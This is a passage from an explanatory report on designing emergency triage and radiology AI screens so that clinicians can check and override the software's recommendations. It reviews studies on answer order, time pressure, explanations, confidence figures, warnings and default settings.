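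The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, or 5% of those on which they and the AI initially disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first kept them from anchoring on the AI's answers, but they anchored on their own instead, which hurt their accuracy because the AI was more accurate than they were.

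This is the best argument for showing the AI's answer first. On the findings that experts find easiest to agree about, the radiologists who saw the AI immediately were 96% accurate when it was right, against 94% for those who answered first. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Seeing the AI first therefore gained two percentage points in one case and lost four in the other. If those differences held for an AI that is right 97% of the time, showing its answer first would produce more correct decisions overall:

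0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 4 ≈ +1.8 percentage points

The differences are too small to establish with 19 people, and a simple count of errors treats a missed emergency like any other mistake. The radiologists also had the same image as the AI, whereas a desk nurse can see things that aren't in the software's data. Still, if a hospital has a very accurate AI and its reviewers have only the information the AI has, it would need a reason beyond average accuracy to make reviewers answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

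Doctors can be much more willing to revise their decisions. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. The first question was where to send the patient, and only 12% chose the correct answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Another 62% chose a heart test within two or three days, 26% would have seen the patient again in a week, and nobody over-triaged. Some physicians said they had felt reassured because the symptoms had gone away.

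The physicians then read advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. The average score across four questions rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman in the role. Much of the gain came from the triage question. Physicians this confident might never have requested advice, so showing it only on request could have left most of the initial errors uncorrected.

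The trial provides less evidence about contesting AI than its scores suggest. The researchers randomised which actor each physician saw, but every physician received the advice, so the trial can't show how much they would have improved just by thinking again. GPT-4 also had a written description of a subtle heart-trace abnormality that the physicians had to spot for themselves. Most importantly, the prepared advice was sound, so the trial measured whether physicians would accept good advice, not whether they could reject bad advice. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended doing the heart test within two or three days, which would have confirmed the mistake of physicians who had already chosen that answer.

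### How time pressure changes the comparison

Time pressure seems to strengthen the influence of whichever answer comes first. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) showed 47 online participants an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a course, then gave them between 10 and 25 seconds to make their own. The researchers had reversed some correct predictions, and participants disagreed with these 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

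Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in that order, extra time made people more likely to move towards the AI. More time therefore reduced agreement with the AI in the other experiment and increased it in this one, but in both it helped people move away from their starting point. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes Cao's results as more mixed, with the effect depending on the task and on the stage at which the time pressure began.

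Extra time alone may not be enough either. In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues allowed more time for the AI's low-confidence predictions. When those predictions were wrong, people did better only if the screen also showed that the AI's confidence was low. People who saw this were 43.8% accurate, compared with about 37% in the other AI groups and 61.8% for people without AI.

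Swaroop and colleagues compared showing people the AI's answer first with having them give their own answer first. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules, with advice from an AI that was often wrong. In the first experiment, people under time pressure took an average of 39 seconds when the AI's answer came first and 56 seconds when they answered first. Accuracy was similar, at 72% and 75%. In a second experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure were again faster when the AI's answer came first, but they followed more of its bad advice. Without time pressure, the two orders did not differ reliably in speed, accuracy or over-reliance.

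If recording her own answer first cost a triage nurse the same 17 seconds, the example department would lose more than an hour a day:

240 × 17 = 4,080 seconds = 68 minutes

At 10 arrivals an hour, the average wait before triage would rise from 8 minutes to about 11. The actual increase should be smaller, because the nurse has to examine the patient anyway and only needs to enter the level she already has in mind. If this step slows her down that much, she may not have been reaching her own judgement before.

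Habits from busy periods may also carry over into quiet ones. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked against a timer kept working quickly after the researchers removed it. None of these time-pressure experiments tested experts in the task, so they are better evidence of how order and speed can interact than of how large the effect would be for a nurse who triages 80 patients a shift.

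### Information alone or with a recommendation

Some researchers want AI to organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the clinician, hoping that people who receive no answer will over-rely on the AI less. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 trauma providers working under time pressure, mostly surgeons and physicians from six US health systems. The accuracy results exclude one participant because of technical problems.

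Each provider worked through 12 vignettes based on real injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recorded voice reported the case for about 90 seconds, and the provider then had 30 more seconds to finish. Three vignettes came with no AI, and three came with a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them and marked abnormal vital signs. The other six had the same display, plus a risk prediction and a recommendation on each treatment when the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

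The odds of a correct decision, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no AI (0.79 to 1.98), which is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or some harm. The odds were 1.44 times as high with information and recommendations as with information alone, but the interval of 0.96 to 2.14 included no difference.

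Only the version with recommendations clearly improved decisions compared with having no AI, but the experiment did not find a clear difference between that version and information alone, so it does not show that recommendations are better. It also included half as many decisions with information alone as with recommendations, which made any benefit from information harder to detect. The results do weaken the view that information alone is the safer choice, because it did not measurably improve decisions, and adding recommendations that were wrong a quarter of the time did not cause the harm that critics might expect.

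The table shows what happened to the decisions for which the researchers had prepared a recommendation.

| Outcome | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Provider moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Provider saw it and gave the right final answer | 132 | 36 |
| Provider saw it and gave the wrong final answer | 69 | 34 |
| Provider ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

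Providers answered correctly 65% of the time (132 of 203) when they saw a correct recommendation and 51% of the time (36 of 71) when they saw a wrong one. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was correct across all decisions with recommendations, including those where the provider moved on before seeing it.

Timing probably explains much of this. About half of all first answers came before the voice had reported the examination findings. Most providers had already answered by the time a recommendation appeared, so many were in effect using a design in which the reviewer answers first. A right recommendation led them to correct a wrong answer in 15 cases, and a wrong recommendation led them to abandon a right answer in only two. Answering first protected them from bad advice but also limited the benefit of good advice. In 51 cases, a provider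 kept a wrong answer after a right recommendation appeared.

The small number of switches also casts some doubt on how much of the advantage came from the recommendations. In the vignettes that ended with a recommendation, final answers chosen while the voice was still speaking, before the recommendation appeared, were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% without AI and 55% with information alone. Part of the gap may arise because the 64% excludes providers who later corrected a wrong answer, but chance or the particular cases may also have contributed.

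Eighteen providers took the recommendations into account, and some valued having a reason to stop and think when the AI disagreed with them. Twelve ignored the recommendations, several because they thought the advice lacked nuance or because they knew nothing about how the AI had learned. One surgeon found it "discomfiting" to see a recommendation that differed from their own decision. A resident worried that they would be more afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency. An average improvement can therefore hide the difference between reviewers who use the advice and those who ignore it, so a hospital should compare each nurse's first and final answers before deciding that a design works.

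The providers worried less about the information display, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". But the display left out anything the team had not yet measured, so someone could see a screen of normal results and not notice that an important one was missing. Designers should therefore show missing measurements too. Showing information alone may also help reviewers over time, because they practise making the judgement themselves. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned from explanations without recommendations but learned nothing when a recommendation followed their own answer.

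### Wording the recommendation

The nurse's task depends on the form of the recommendation. The system can present the same calculation as "level 3", as "4% risk of needing critical care", as a question about the patient's colour, or as a list of reasons for levels 2 and 3.

A proposed triage level is the easiest form to act on and record. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing their display, 17 wanted to see the recommended treatment and 15 wanted the probability. But a level doesn't show how close the decision was. If the cutoff for level 2 is a 5% risk, patients at 4.9% and 0.5% could both appear as level 3.

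A risk figure shows that difference, but the nurse still has to turn the percentage into a place in the queue, and two nurses may do it differently. One physician, interviewed about a display that showed "medium risk", wanted to know whether the system was recommending the treatment. A department that shows a risk figure should show the cutoff beside it.

A question can prompt the nurse to look for evidence that the software lacks. For example, "Is he sweating or a poor colour?" gives her a reason to look at the patient, and her answer can change the triage level. This format has had little direct testing, and she would soon answer a long list of questions from habit. Designers should use one or two questions per patient, based on the errors that the silent trial revealed.

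Showing the reviewer reasons for and against a triage level would let her compare competing explanations. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, designed two versions of this for diagnosis. In one, a single system argues for two diagnoses. In the other, two systems each argue for a different diagnosis. They had no results when they published the design. The arguments would take a long time to read at a desk with four minutes per patient, and if the AI's first choice is usually right, most of the opposing arguments will support a wrong level. This approach makes more sense in care-needs classification, where the reviewer may have days.

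A shorter alternative is to state what the recommendation assumes and what would change it, such as "Level 3, assuming he takes no medicine that slows the pulse." The nurse can check that with one question. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested a system that does this when it matches patients to clinical trials. A clinician preferred its rationales in 13 of 16 comparisons with one other system and 11 of 16 with another. One clinician's preference does not show that the wording helps people catch errors.

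The options given to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI also need careful wording. In another part of the trial-matching study, the clinician judged 32 patient-trial pairs before seeing the verdict of a panel of five AI judges, and disagreed with the panel on 15. The researchers then asked the clinician to revise their own judgement, stand by it, or mark the case as ambiguous, and to give a one-line reason. The clinician revised four, stood by one and marked ten as ambiguous.

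The clinician therefore rarely used the explicit permission to stand by the first verdict, although they saw only arguments that supported the AI panel. The third option, marking a case as ambiguous, was more informative. The ten ambiguous cases were mostly about whether a fact missing from the record should exclude a patient or could wait until a screening visit. With only two options, they would have looked like errors by either the clinician or the panel.

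A triage screen could offer "keep 2", "change to 3" and "not sure yet". The third would leave the patient at the more urgent level and remind the nurse to look again within ten minutes, in line with the rule for disputes. The department would also learn from "not sure yet" responses which patients its criteria don't cover clearly.

### When the AI reorders the queue

A reordered queue is the hardest form of AI triage to contest, because it takes effect before anyone sees a recommendation. Suppose that 40 chest X-rays are waiting, a radiologist spends five minutes on each, and the software moves one from 5th place to 35th:

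30 × 5 = 150 minutes

The patient waits two and a half hours longer, or more if urgent images arrive in the meantime. The radiologist sees no recommendation she could reject. She may read every image in front of her correctly, and the log will show no overrides, which a manager could mistake for agreement with the AI.

An emergency triage nurse meets every patient, including those the AI rates as low urgency. But when the AI ranks images on a worklist, a low rank also delays the review that could reveal the error.

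Hospitals may accept this because direct ranking, which did better in Gurvich and Van Mieghem's comparison, reduces the harm from waiting. According to Kellogg Insight, Van Mieghem argues that the aim is to avoid the harm of making the wrong patient wait too long, which is different from diagnosing accurately.

A bare rank probably gives a reviewer less to dispute than a specific finding does, though this is an inference, because the researchers did not study oversight. If software reports "no collapsed lung", a radiologist can check the X-ray and see whether the report is wrong. A rank of "35th" doesn't describe any feature of the image. It also depends on what else is waiting, so the same X-ray might be 35th on a busy morning and 5th at night. To dispute the rank, she would have to judge many of the other images too, which would defeat the purpose of the list.

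Shorter average waiting times can still justify direct ranking, but the hospital then needs a way to find errors that doesn't rely on a radiologist disagreeing with a number.

### Matching the design to the setting

For a desk nurse, the best starting point is to have her enter a triage level before she sees the AI's. She can see things that the software can't, answering first keeps her in practice, and the step should take only a few seconds once she has examined the patient. If a patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, she should skip the step and make the entry afterwards. The department should check for nurses who answer before taking vital signs or who nearly always enter 3, since both patterns suggest that they are answering only to reveal the AI's level.

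The screen should then treat the two directions of disagreement differently. If the AI's level is more urgent than hers, it should appear immediately with the three options above. If it is less urgent, she could see it on request. That way, an AI that under-triages the grey, sweating patient does not press her to lower a correct level 2. If she and the AI disagreed about 20% of patients, half in each direction, and each message took 20 seconds, the example department would spend eight minutes a day on them:

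240 × 0.20 × 0.5 × 20 = 480 seconds

This arrangement gives up some of the AI's help against over-triage. A department whose main problem is crowding might show both kinds of disagreement and rely on the second signature to catch wrongly lowered urgency ratings. If the software mostly over-triages, any department should first adjust its cutoffs, then monitor how much reviewers rely on the remaining messages. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people without time pressure followed more bad advice when they saw the AI's answer first on only some puzzles than when they saw it first on all of them.

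Telephone nurses need information during the call, and any recommendation should come at the end. If a triage level appeared after two minutes, the nurse might stop asking questions, and she can't see the patient, whose appearance might make her doubt it. *Human-Driven Clinical Assessments*, by Berge, Guribye and colleagues, describes a system they designed for Norwegian telephone nurses. It suggests topics for the conversation, organises the symptoms already discussed and subtly marks dangerous combinations, but leaves the assessment to the nurse. The short paper reports no results for patients, but the approach suits a task in which most errors come from questions nobody asked.

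After the nurse enters her urgency level, the software could show its own level if it is more urgent, while the caller is still on the line. She can then ask another question without having to ring back. None of these designs helps callers whom an AI agent does not put through to the nurse, so the service still has to check a sample of those calls.

On a radiology worklist, the software has to run first because it orders the images before anyone reads them. The radiologist can still read each image before seeing any finding or urgency label. But the image's position in the list gives her a hint, because she will expect images near the top to be abnormal and those near the bottom to be normal.

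The hospital can weaken that hint and also look for ranking errors by putting a randomly chosen low-ranked image in every tenth place. This adds no reading work, because someone has to read those images anyway, but each one delays the images behind it by five minutes. The list should also have a maximum wait, after which an image moves to the top. The doctor who ordered the X-ray should be able to move it up with a phone call, since she has seen the patient and may be the only person who knows the rank is wrong.

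## Explanations, confidence figures and warnings on the screen

Designers usually show reasons, percentages and warnings alongside the AI's triage level to help the nurse judge the recommendation. These can help her adopt the AI's level when her own was wrong, or keep her own when the AI's is wrong. An item that makes every recommendation more convincing helps her correct her own errors but also makes her more likely to accept the AI's. An item helps her contest a recommendation only if it differs when the recommendation is wrong, in a way she can recognise within seconds.

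### Six explanations of one wrong recommendation

The grey, sweating patient from the earlier example, whom the AI rates level 3 instead of 2, is 68 and complains of tiredness and an upset stomach. His pulse is 84 and his other vital signs are normal. He takes a beta-blocker, but his record doesn't list it. The software could explain its recommendation in at least six ways.

A feature list shows the inputs that drove the score, such as "normal pulse" and "normal blood pressure". If the nurse has asked about the patient's medicines, she can see that the software relied on a pulse that his beta-blocker may have kept down. Otherwise, she is likely to find the normal readings reassuring.

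An explanation might state what would have changed the result, such as "level 2 if the pulse were above 100". The reviewer may then realise that this patient's pulse could stay below 100 however ill he is. But this kind of explanation can refer only to the software's inputs, so it will never mention a sign that isn't among them, such as the patient looking grey.

The software could also show similar past patients, most of whom were probably level 3. They would resemble him in age, complaint and vital signs, but perhaps not in colour. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a Hong Kong system that searches 3,000 past visits, of which 1,705 were in the middle category and only 120 in the second most urgent. With such a database, many searches will return mostly middle-category patients. If nurses under-triaged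 some of those patients, their recorded levels would wrongly support under-triaging him too. Showing what later happened to them would be more useful than showing the level they received.

The guideline rule is easier to check because the nurse applies it herself. She can see that "No high-risk situation identified; two or more resources expected" is a doubtful claim about the patient.

A free-text rationale from a language model might read: "Symptoms are non-specific, vital signs are stable and there is no chest pain, so an urgent heart problem is unlikely." This sounds like a colleague's reasoning. An experienced nurse may object that older people can have heart attacks without chest pain, but a hurried one may be persuaded.

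Finally, a list of missing data might read "no medicines on record; skin colour not assessed". It shows the reviewer what she can find out that the software can't, without favouring any triage level. Reviewers would soon stop noticing a list that was the same for every patient, so the unusual gap, here the medicines, should come first.

Wong and Wong's system reaches one provisional triage level from the patient's clinical risk, another from the guideline and a third from past cases, then writes a rationale that reconciles them. It matched the senior nurses' agreed level in 80.2% of 236 past visits, compared with 54.2% for the same language model without the guideline and past cases. No reviewer used the explanations, so the result measures only the software's accuracy. A screen could show the nurse the provisional levels whenever they differ, as a warning specific to that patient.

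Hong and colleagues found that clinicians consider technical graphics burdensome and prefer plain-language summaries that follow clinical guidelines. However, a preferred format doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw an AI's advice with a list of features, similar examples or only figures on the AI's past performance. On average, they identified between 60% and 62% of the infected patients, whichever format they saw.

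### Heatmaps and biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians resist bad advice. The randomised study included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail, in two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%.

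| AI shown to clinicians | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased advice by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have removed more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

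These explanations did contain evidence of the error. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but the clinician has to work out why that matters. The explanation "high likelihood because the patient is over 80" might have been easier to reject, but the study did not test that wording.

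### Whether language-model rationales do better

Language models can now put such reasons into words, and newer experiments show larger benefits. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. A step-by-step rationale raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

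Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step rationale helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the rationale and 30.6% with the short output. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, they followed it 94.0% of the time with the rationale and 81.2% with the short output. The rationale therefore seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses, even when its reasoning was faulty.

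Radiologists did worst on this measure with the list of five diagnoses, following its first choice 80.0% of the time when both diagnosis and explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. Part of the difference may come from the cases, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven of the 20 cases with the list and on four with the rationale.

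Cited sources can be persuasive too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the model's was right, but not both.

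| What the physician did | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had some reason to rely on the sources. The model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% when they did not. But when a source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is a small sample, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise whether a source seemed supportive, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. At a triage desk, a quotation from the guideline could be accurate and still not apply to the patient.

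Research outside medicine is mixed. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. This supports showing reviewers short reasons that they can check. But *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise found that explanations raised people's confidence without making them more accurate than they were when shown only the AI's prediction.

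Language-model rationales seem to differ from heatmaps in how much they can improve average accuracy, but these experiments offer little evidence that the rationales make people better at resisting wrong advice.

There is also the technical objection that the steps a language model writes may not represent the process that produced its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and argues that designers should stop asking models for reasons to show to users. That goes too far for triage. One of ChatGPT Health's asthma responses mentioned raised carbon dioxide, which a nurse could have used whether or not the text described how the model reached its answer. Nurses should treat a rationale as a list of claims to check against the patient.

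Checking takes time, however. The step-by-step rationales in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment averaged 189 words. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, one would take:

189 ÷ 240 × 60 ≈ 47 seconds

Reading the full explanation takes more than half of the 90 seconds the triage nurse has left after taking vital signs and typing. The screen should show one or two reasons the nurse can check and keep the full text behind a button.

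### Trusting a recommendation less and still accepting it

Hospitals often ask staff whether they trust a new system, but the answers may be a poor guide to what staff do with its advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) studied 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right and gained or lost points accordingly.

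After adjustment, participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than right ones. Yet they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%).

Both results can be true. Suppose a nurse accepts any recommendation she rates 4 or higher for trust. If she rates correct recommendations 5.2 on average and wrong ones 4.4, the questionnaire will show that she can tell them apart, but she will usually accept both. She may also accept advice she doubts because she has no better answer or no quick way to check it.

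General attitudes toward AI are even less informative, since the trust in AI that participants reported before the first case had no clear relationship with their trust in individual recommendations. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians rated their trust in the system at 5.18 out of 7 and became more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

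Choudhury and colleagues call their study a pilot, and its 50% figure is not an estimate for a real triage desk. Participants came from a paid online panel that did not independently check their licences. They had no patient to examine, and half of them had 45 seconds per case. The researchers counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections, but leaving those out changes the figures only slightly, to 52% and 13%.

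Other clinicians accept too little of the AI's advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right kept their answer 85.6% of the time when the advice was wrong, but those who were wrong adopted correct advice only 10.0% of the time. A message that raised trust might help those dermatologists but harm the nurses in the pilot. A hospital therefore needs to know what advice its own staff accept and reject before it tries to change how much they trust the system.

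### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

The simplest remedy for people accepting too many of an AI's recommendations is a warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease by which colour was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of colours. The table gives the average error rate on those ten images.

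| Experiment | What participants read or received | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | 15–19% |
| 2 | No warning | 24–35% |
| 3 | General warning about errors and bias | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

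The ranges in the second experiment come from separate groups, for whom the AI either missed the disease or reported it wrongly.

In the first experiment, describing the AI's accuracy as "20% wrong" rather than "80% correct" seemed to help, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the images with AI advice. The general warning reduced these errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference to them in the third, which repeated the second with an extra group that worked without AI.

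That extra group shows how much harm remained. People who received the warning and the AI's advice made 28 percentage points more errors on these images than people who worked alone:

32 − 4 = 28

The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had received the warning made errors on 15% of similar images. The error rate was 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for people who had never had AI advice. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had AI advice.

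Reviewers can't tell from a general warning which recommendations are wrong. In the first experiment, the people who received no accuracy figure later estimated that 22.3% of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. This was the closest estimate of the three groups (the true figure was 16.7%), but they had still followed more bad advice than either of the other groups. A triage nurse who knows that the AI under-triages 3% of patients still has to work out which patients those are.

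A warning about a particular weakness, such as "This software often under-triages people who take medicines that slow the pulse," should be more useful than a general one because it prompts the reviewer to ask whether the patient takes them. Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning, though the AI in their study made a consistent error that one could have described. The department should base these warnings on the errors it found in its silent trial and show each one only when relevant.

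### What a percentage on the screen means

A percentage beside a recommendation can be a risk figure, which estimates the chance that the patient will deteriorate, or a confidence figure, which estimates the chance that the recommendation is right. If the figures are well calibrated, about five of every 100 patients with a 5% risk figure should deteriorate, and about 90 of every 100 recommendations with 90% confidence should be right. The usual check is to compare the predicted and observed shares at each level of confidence. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* recommends repeating this check after the system goes into use.

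The example department could start during its 14-day silent trial. If 24 patients a day had a risk figure of about 5%, then about 17 of them should deteriorate over the two weeks:

24 × 14 × 0.05 = 16.8

If 40 deteriorated, the software would be seriously underestimating the risk.

Even a well-calibrated figure can mislead the nurse about an unusual patient. Suppose the software gives 100 people a risk of 4%, including the grey, sweating man. Ninety of them look well and have a true risk of 1%. Ten are grey and sweating and have a true risk of 31%. The software doesn't receive skin colour, so it can't separate the two groups:

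90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.31 = 4

Four of the 100 patients deteriorate, as the software predicted, but 4% is far too low for this patient. The nurse can see which group he belongs to and should not abandon level 2 because of the 4% figure.

A second problem is that a single percentage hides how uncertain the estimate is for an unusual patient. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's estimates are less certain for people with rare combinations of characteristics, because its developers had few similar patients to learn from. In one of its examples, a 54-year-old with a head injury has an estimated 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. That whole range indicates high risk, but an interval from 8% to 89% would give the doctor almost no information.

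Accounting for a model's uncertainty can also move a patient across a cutoff. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The ordinary calculation gives 5.1%, but averaging over the model's uncertainty gives 4.7%. A triage system with a 5% cutoff for level 2 could move a patient between levels for the same reason.

However, these intervals reflect only the uncertainty that comes from the model's limited data. They don't account for facts the software never receives, so the 4% figure for the grey, sweating man could have a narrow interval and still be badly wrong.

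Displaying the AI's confidence has not reliably improved decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that its confidence was low did not help them decide better. In another, by Kim and colleagues, people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged, but they were no more accurate. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people learned to correct for misleading confidence figures, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy, but they had many trials to learn from. Triage nurses often don't find out what happened to their patients, so they have less chance to learn this.

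### A specification for the evidence panel

The evidence panel should appear with the AI's triage level, after the nurse has entered her own. It should take no more than about 15 seconds to read, or about 60 words. In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured people's decisions with something similar, whether or not it helped. "Reasonable" means the case for the item rests on argument.

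| Item | Example for the grey, sweating patient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "No medicines on record" | Reasonable |
| A question about what the software can't see | "Is he sweating or a poor colour?" | Reasonable |
| One or two reasons tied to facts about the patient | "Pulse of 84 lowered the urgency" | Tested outside medicine, with some benefit |
| The guideline rule, with its wording | "No high-risk situation identified" | Tested with cited sources, which made both right and wrong advice more persuasive |
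| What would change the level | "Level 2 if pulse above 100" | Reasonable |
| A known weakness | "Check for medicines that slow the pulse" | General warnings tested, with mixed results; specific ones only reasonable |
| A risk figure with its range and the cutoff | "4% (range 2–7%); level 2 starts at 5%" | Confidence displays tested, with mixed results; this format only reasonable |

The first two items should always appear, because they direct the nurse's attention back to the patient. The others should appear only when they could affect the decision. The risk figure should not be shown until the department has checked its calibration locally. The panel should leave out heatmaps, lists of five alternatives and general confidence scores unless the department's own tests show that they help.

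*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one such test. Researchers secretly replaced the software's explanations with scrambled ones and compared clinicians' decisions. A department could do the same with invented patients. If nurses make the same decisions with scrambled explanations as with real ones, reading the explanations takes up their time without helping them judge the recommendation.

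## Designing the controls for accepting and overriding

After reading the evidence panel, the nurse must record a triage level. The layout of the approval screen can influence which level she records, because busy people often choose the quickest option.

### Preselected levels, buttons and steps

If the screen opens with the AI's level already selected, that level stands unless the nurse changes it. Studies of electronic health records suggest that such defaults have large effects. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed its prescribing screen so that patients got the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. The generic share rose from 75.3% to 98.4% (Patel, Day and colleagues, 2016, *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record*). Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018) studied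 two emergency departments whose record system began filling in ten tablets as the default quantity for opioid painkillers. Doctors could still type any number, but the share of prescriptions for exactly ten tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%.

Those defaults probably did good, since a generic drug suits nearly every patient. The AI's triage level also suits most patients, but the nurse is there for the few it doesn't suit. Suppose the nurses in the example department would otherwise correct half of the day's 7.2 under-triage errors, and a preselected level discouraged one in four of those corrections:

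3.6 × 0.25 = 0.9

About one more patient a day would wait at the wrong triage level. The one-in-four figure is only an assumption, but the risk is easy to avoid by preselecting nothing. The nurse then spends a second or two tapping a level, which she has to do anyway if she answers before seeing the AI's recommendation.

The arrangement of the options matters too. In *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set* (2015), Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues gave primary care clinicians written cases with a menu of treatments. When the menu grouped the more aggressive treatments under one heading instead of listing each separately, clinicians chose them about 12 percentage points less often. A triage screen with a large "Accept level 3" button and a small "Change" link similarly groups the other four levels under one word. The study's patients were hypothetical, and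 the effect of button size on triage decisions remains largely untested. Still, giving all five levels buttons of equal size has no real downside. The buttons should stay in the same order for every patient, so that a hurried nurse doesn't hit the wrong one.

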